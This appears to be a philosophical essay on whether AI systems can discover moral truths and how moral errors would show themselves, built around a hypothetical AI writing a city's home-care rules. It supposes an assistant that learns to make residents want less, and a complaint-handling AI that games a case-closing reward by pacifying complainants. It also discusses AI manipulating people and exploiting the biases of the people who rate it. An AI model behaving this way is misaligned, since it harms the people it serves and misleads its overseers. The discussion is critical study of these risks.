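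The post also points out that people know many things they cannot check directly, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the observable universe. This example is of limited help, because we believe in those stars on the basis of physical theories that have passed many other tests, and Harman's complaint was that moral theories lack this kind of support. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that we could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

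Shulman's test might also favour a method that leads to scepticism about morality. Scientists have often succeeded by refusing to believe in things that explain nothing. An AI system that did well in science by following this rule might apply it to ethics, agree with Leiter that moral facts don't improve our explanations, and conclude that there aren't any. One reader commented under the post that superintelligent AI will reject moral realism and that philosophers will still refuse to accept its conclusion. If Enoch is right that we can have good reason to believe in facts that explain nothing, those philosophers might be right, since a rule that works in physics could be wrong for ethics.

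We could also test AI systems on moral questions that people once got wrong. Suppose researchers trained several systems only on text from before 1600, and one of them concluded that every country should abolish slavery. It could not have copied the abolitionists, because their movement began later, but it might have picked up the unease about slavery that Brown finds in much older writing. We would count its answer as a success only because we already believe that slavery is wrong, so the test would be less help with questions that still divide us, such as how much the suffering of fish matters.

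## What would reveal that an AI system had made a moral error?

Anyone who tests an AI system's moral judgement has to decide in advance which answers are right. Perhaps people could instead discover a moral error from its consequences, as they discover that a bridge is too weak. Imagine a city with 2,700 disabled residents who need help washing, dressing and eating at home. The city can pay for a limited number of hours of care, and it asks an AI system to write rules for sharing them out.

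The system gives more hours of care to people whose life satisfaction would rise more. Residents who became disabled as adults miss their old lives and hate going to bed early. But 300 residents have been disabled since birth. Carers have always given them supper and put them to bed in a single visit that ends at seven, and most of these residents say they don't mind. Under the rules, they get four and a half fewer hours a week than other residents with the same physical needs. Officials study the rules and approve them. Average satisfaction rises, as the system predicted, and the public is pleased.

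Suppose that the rules are wrong all the same, because they discount these 300 people's interest in deciding how to spend their evenings.

### A bridge that sags

Suppose the same system designs a footbridge and makes one beam too thin. Before the bridge opens, engineers load it with tanks of water, and the beam sags further than it should. They would see this whether or not the public liked the bridge. Some engineering errors take much longer to appear. Steel may crack only after thirty years of traffic, but inspectors know to look for cracks, and when they find one they agree that something is wrong.

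The home-care rules could contain errors of this kind too. If the system underestimated how long carers spend driving between homes, they would arrive late, and the city would soon find out why. The moral error would remain even if all the system's predictions were accurate. It is also harder to recognise than a bridge failure, because everyone agrees that a bridge should hold people up, but people agree much less about what a fair division of care should achieve.

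### Which difference matters?

Supervenience implies that wrong rules must differ from right ones in some natural respect. Suppose the right rules would give equal hours to people with equal physical needs. The 300 residents would then get four more hours a week each, and the other 2,400 would lose half an hour each. An auditor could find this difference in the city's records in an afternoon.

But she would find many other differences. Under the present rules, carers drive fewer miles, people in the hilly part of the city get shorter visits, and average satisfaction is higher. She could not tell from the records which of these differences makes the rules wrong, and some of them look like improvements. The difference that matters might not be in the records. If the city had once promised these residents never to cut their hours, breaking that promise could make the rules wrong, and an auditor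 who looked only at hours and satisfaction would miss it.

Counting complaints would not help her much. The right rules might well produce more complaints than the wrong ones, because they would take half an hour from each of 2,400 people, who would notice the loss.

### What each position would have us look for

| | What could people observe? | Who could observe it? | How soon? | What would mark it as an error, not just an unpopular result? |
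|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | The beam sags under a test load | Engineers | Before the bridge opens | The bridge can't do what everyone agrees it is for |
| Reductive naturalism (Railton's version) | Residents who try later evenings refuse to give them up | Residents and researchers | Within months, if someone runs a trial | The rules give some people's interests less weight than others' |
| Non-reductive naturalism | Friendships, health and independence decline together | Families, doctors and social workers | Perhaps after several years | The rules damage goods that normally support one another, without enough gain elsewhere |
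| Non-naturalism | What the rules do to people, but no effect of their wrongness | Anyone who studies the rules | Before they take effect, or never | A good moral argument against them |
| Expressivism | What the rules do to people, and how people feel about it | Anyone who learns the facts | As soon as someone who would object learns them | The critic's own moral standards, which can condemn popular rules |

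The trial in the second row would deliberately give residents an experience like Lonnie's with clear drinks. Researchers could give fifty of the 300 residents a late visit every evening for three months and then offer them their old routine back. If nearly all of them refused, although their satisfaction scores had hardly changed, then on Railton's account this would be evidence that late evenings were in their interest all along. The researchers would still have to find out how much the other residents would lose, since people are often reluctant to give up anything they have. A reductive naturalist who defines rightness as whatever produces the most satisfaction would conclude from the same trial that the rules were right, and the trial couldn't show which definition is correct.

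Boyd would look for wider damage. People who are in bed by seven can't sing in a choir, see friends who work during the day, or attend the council meetings where they might argue for better rules. Each loss makes the others worse. To check that the rules were responsible, rather than something else such as a closed bus route, researchers could compare the city with a similar one that gives equal hours. The comparison could show that the rules caused the damage, but someone would still have to weigh the damage against what the other residents had gained.

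A non-naturalist might find the error soonest. Before the rules take effect, a clerk could ask whether the city would also pay lower wages to people who grew up poor, on the grounds that they are used to having little. If it wouldn't, it is hard to see why being used to early nights should count against anyone. Naturalists can also use this argument without waiting for the rules to do damage.

Expressivists can also accept the clerk's argument. Suppose an official approves of the rules until she imagines carers putting her own son to bed at seven for the rest of his life, and then says she was mistaken. Simon Blackburn would say that her attitude has changed and she regards the change as an improvement. She can think this even if everyone else still likes the rules. But if a colleague considers the same facts and remains content, only a further moral judgement could settle which of them has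 the better attitude.

The positions predict the same observations, although the second column of the table may suggest otherwise. The early nights, the missed choir practices and the residents' refusal to go back would be the same whichever position was true. The positions disagree about whether these events are effects of the wrongness, and about what makes them count against the rules. So we can't find out which position is true by watching what happens in the city.

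### Effects that nobody recognises

An injustice can have effects without those effects revealing it. Similarly, carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler can give a family headaches for weeks while they blame a virus.

Suppose some of the 300 residents become depressed because they spend so many hours alone in bed. Their doctors prescribe antidepressants and note that depression is common among disabled people. An evening-class tutor assumes two of her students have lost interest. If the rules had been just, these residents would have been free in the evenings, and fewer would have become depressed. So the injustice passes Sturgeon's counterfactual test, and if he is right about moral explanations, it helps to explain the prescriptions. Yet neither the doctors nor the tutor has any reason to suspect the rules.

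The increase in prescriptions would reveal the error only if someone noticed it, traced it to the rules, and thought it counted against the rules. An economist might do the first two and decide that higher average satisfaction justified a little more depression. So even if Sturgeon's reply to Harman succeeds completely, it shows at most that there may be moral errors for people to notice, not that people will notice them.

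### How an AI system could weaken the feedback

The feedback Railton describes depends on people being dissatisfied when others neglect their interests, and on their dissatisfaction reaching whoever makes the rules. An AI system could interfere with either.

Suppose the city gives each resident a talking assistant trained to raise satisfaction scores. It might do so by helping residents live better. But it might also learn, perhaps without its makers intending it, that scores rise when it praises an early night and avoids mentioning what the neighbours do in the evening. Families and schools have always taught some people to want little, but unlike the assistant, they could not adjust the lesson to each person every day.

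Asking residents whether they want to stay up later may not be enough, for a reason the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. A very capable system may be able to predict that a person will give one answer to one wording of a question and a different answer to another. For example, a resident may say yes both to "Are you happy with your routine?" and to "Would you like to go out in the evening, as your neighbours do?" The system would then have to decide which wording lets residents speak for themselves and which one manipulates them. Carlsmith thinks we don't yet understand that distinction well, and that AI systems systematically manipulating people could be a catastrophe we never recover from.

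Now suppose some residents do complain, and an AI system handles their complaints. If its makers rewarded it for closing cases quickly, it might apologise and arrange one late visit for each person who complained. Those people would be content for a while, the list of open cases would be empty, and the rules would stay the same. Human clerks pacify people this way too. But a clerk who had granted the same request forty times would probably begin to wonder about the rules, and people the clerk had turned away might find one another and organise. Even if the system permanently allowed late visits for anyone who complained, it would not help the residents who had learned not to ask.

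A bridge doesn't have this problem, because persuasion can't change how much a beam sags. Engineers can hide a crack with paint, but the crack keeps growing.

AI systems could also strengthen the feedback. One that talked to every housebound resident could discover that forty people across the city had separately asked for later visits, and report this to the council. The city could also keep the old rules in one district for comparison, and pay people who don't work for the system's makers to interview residents. These precautions would produce better evidence of how the rules affect people, but officials could not learn from it how much an evening matters.

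### Carlsmith on research that experiments can't check

AI companies hope that AI systems will do more and more of the research needed to make later systems safe. This will only work if someone can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes kinds of research by how people can check them. Some research can be checked with a score, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Most sciences use experiments and mathematical proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue about it. This category includes philosophy and some of the work of judging whether a new AI system is safe. It doesn't include Einstein's theory of relativity, which was a conceptual breakthrough but could be checked by calculation and observation.

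Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, since their disagreements about it last so long. An AI system may learn to appeal to any biases held by the people who evaluate its work. For example, if the city's officials are impressed by satisfaction scores, a system that learns from their ratings will write rules that raise those scores.

Other subjects have ways to work around this. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050, but we can check who forecast the last five years well. Researchers who can't grade the hardest physics problems can train a system on easy ones and test it on slightly harder ones, which gives them some idea of how it will do on the hardest. Carlsmith thinks ethics offers no empirical feedback of this kind, since people's agreement doesn't show that they are right.

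Two people can agree about every result of the home-care trial and still grade the rules differently, so the trial can't serve the same purpose as an accurate forecast, though Railton and Boyd would call this too pessimistic.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to need philosophy because they will face cases unlike any in their training. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our present moral practices to this case, yet we may still care that AI systems extend them as we would. He therefore wants systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

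This standard suits an expressivist, or anyone who thinks moral facts depend on human attitudes. A realist will object that people might reflect carefully and still be wrong. If nearly everyone in the city would endorse the home-care rules on reflection, a system that wrote them would meet Carlsmith's standard, even though we have supposed the rules are wrong.

He is nevertheless fairly hopeful. Current models already strike him as better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. Researchers can experiment on how AI systems generalise and use the results to improve how they evaluate philosophy. He would also train systems on good examples of philosophical reasoning and use tools that reveal how the systems reach their conclusions. Most philosophical mistakes are not disastrous, and a system doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill everyone.

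In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objected that Carlsmith overlooks how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different figures. In such a case, someone has to think about what each figure measures before more data will help. If the reader is right, companies that want AI systems to do science will have to make them good at conceptual thinking anyway. That is encouraging, but a scientist who misunderstands what a figure measures will probably make a prediction that fails, while officials who think that only satisfaction matters may never make a failed prediction.

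Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful than Carlsmith. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that even AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage safety research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading assessments of whether a new system is safe. They expect the results to contain undetected systematic errors because much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge.

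### Wei Dai on hands and philosophy

Early AI image generators often drew people with six fingers or two thumbs on one hand. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that future AI systems may be similarly bad at philosophy while being very good at other things. In both cases there are few good examples to learn from. But it is much harder to recognise bad philosophy than a six-fingered hand, and much harder to produce more good philosophy than to photograph more hands. Dai later noted that AI-generated hands had become much better, as his comparison would lead us to expect of an error that everyone can see.

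Dai worries that AI systems will transform science and technology before they become good at philosophy, leaving people to make many urgent decisions with bad philosophical advice. In a forum comment, he calls it "enormously risky" to go through this transition without AI systems that can reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves, even if the systems we have accept correction. Such systems could help us by producing arguments, but there might soon be more than anyone could read, and many people would be tempted to let the systems draw the conclusions too. He also writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that we may not be able to defend ourselves against persuasion by AI until we understand what good philosophical reasoning is, which could take decades.

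One commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* replied that we would easily notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not willingly give them power, just as nobody would employ one as a mathematician if it was bad at maths. The commenter added that if philosophy is hard to evaluate, this is no more pressing than other evaluation problems, such as spotting an economic policy that looks good but isn't. Dai answered that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas people might use new technology to fix their present values permanently. The comparison with maths also seems weak, because a false proof contains a step that other mathematicians can find, whereas the officials in our city read and understood the rules and still approved them.

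Another suggestion is to build several models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with one another and with careful human thinkers, and do only what most of them consider acceptable. Dai replies under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that all the models may fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that we don't test because nobody has thought of them yet. For instance, if no one had asked whether people can get used to being treated unfairly, no one would have tested the home-care system for that mistake.

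A more radical reply, in a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, is that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and that people think better when they regularly learn from experience that they were wrong. The commenter claimed to have learned more from running a company than from reading. Dai asked which philosophical questions this was supposed to clarify. Running a home-care service would teach someone a lot about carers' tiredness and clients' loneliness, but if the clients said they were satisfied, a manager could run one for years without discovering any mistakes in the rules.

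Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic than Dai about what AI systems will learn without special effort. Evolution did not select our ancestors for getting philosophical questions right, but it gave us a general ability to reason that we can apply to them, and training might do the same for AI systems. If it doesn't, philosophers could still train systems somewhat better than themselves, because good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Those systems would then evaluate the next ones, and so on. At each stage, the evaluators would grade the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the conclusion.

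Dai, in a comment on Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, doubts that human evaluations remain safe once a superhuman system is trying to score well on them. He also points out that philosophers disagree so much that a great deal of human philosophy must be mistaken, which leaves it unclear whose judgement should start the process. The process also has the same weakness as Shulman's test, since a system can reason perfectly from a mistaken starting point. If a home-care system assumed that only satisfaction matters, evaluators who graded only its reasoning would give it full marks. To mark it down for the assumption, they would have to rely on their own view of what matters.
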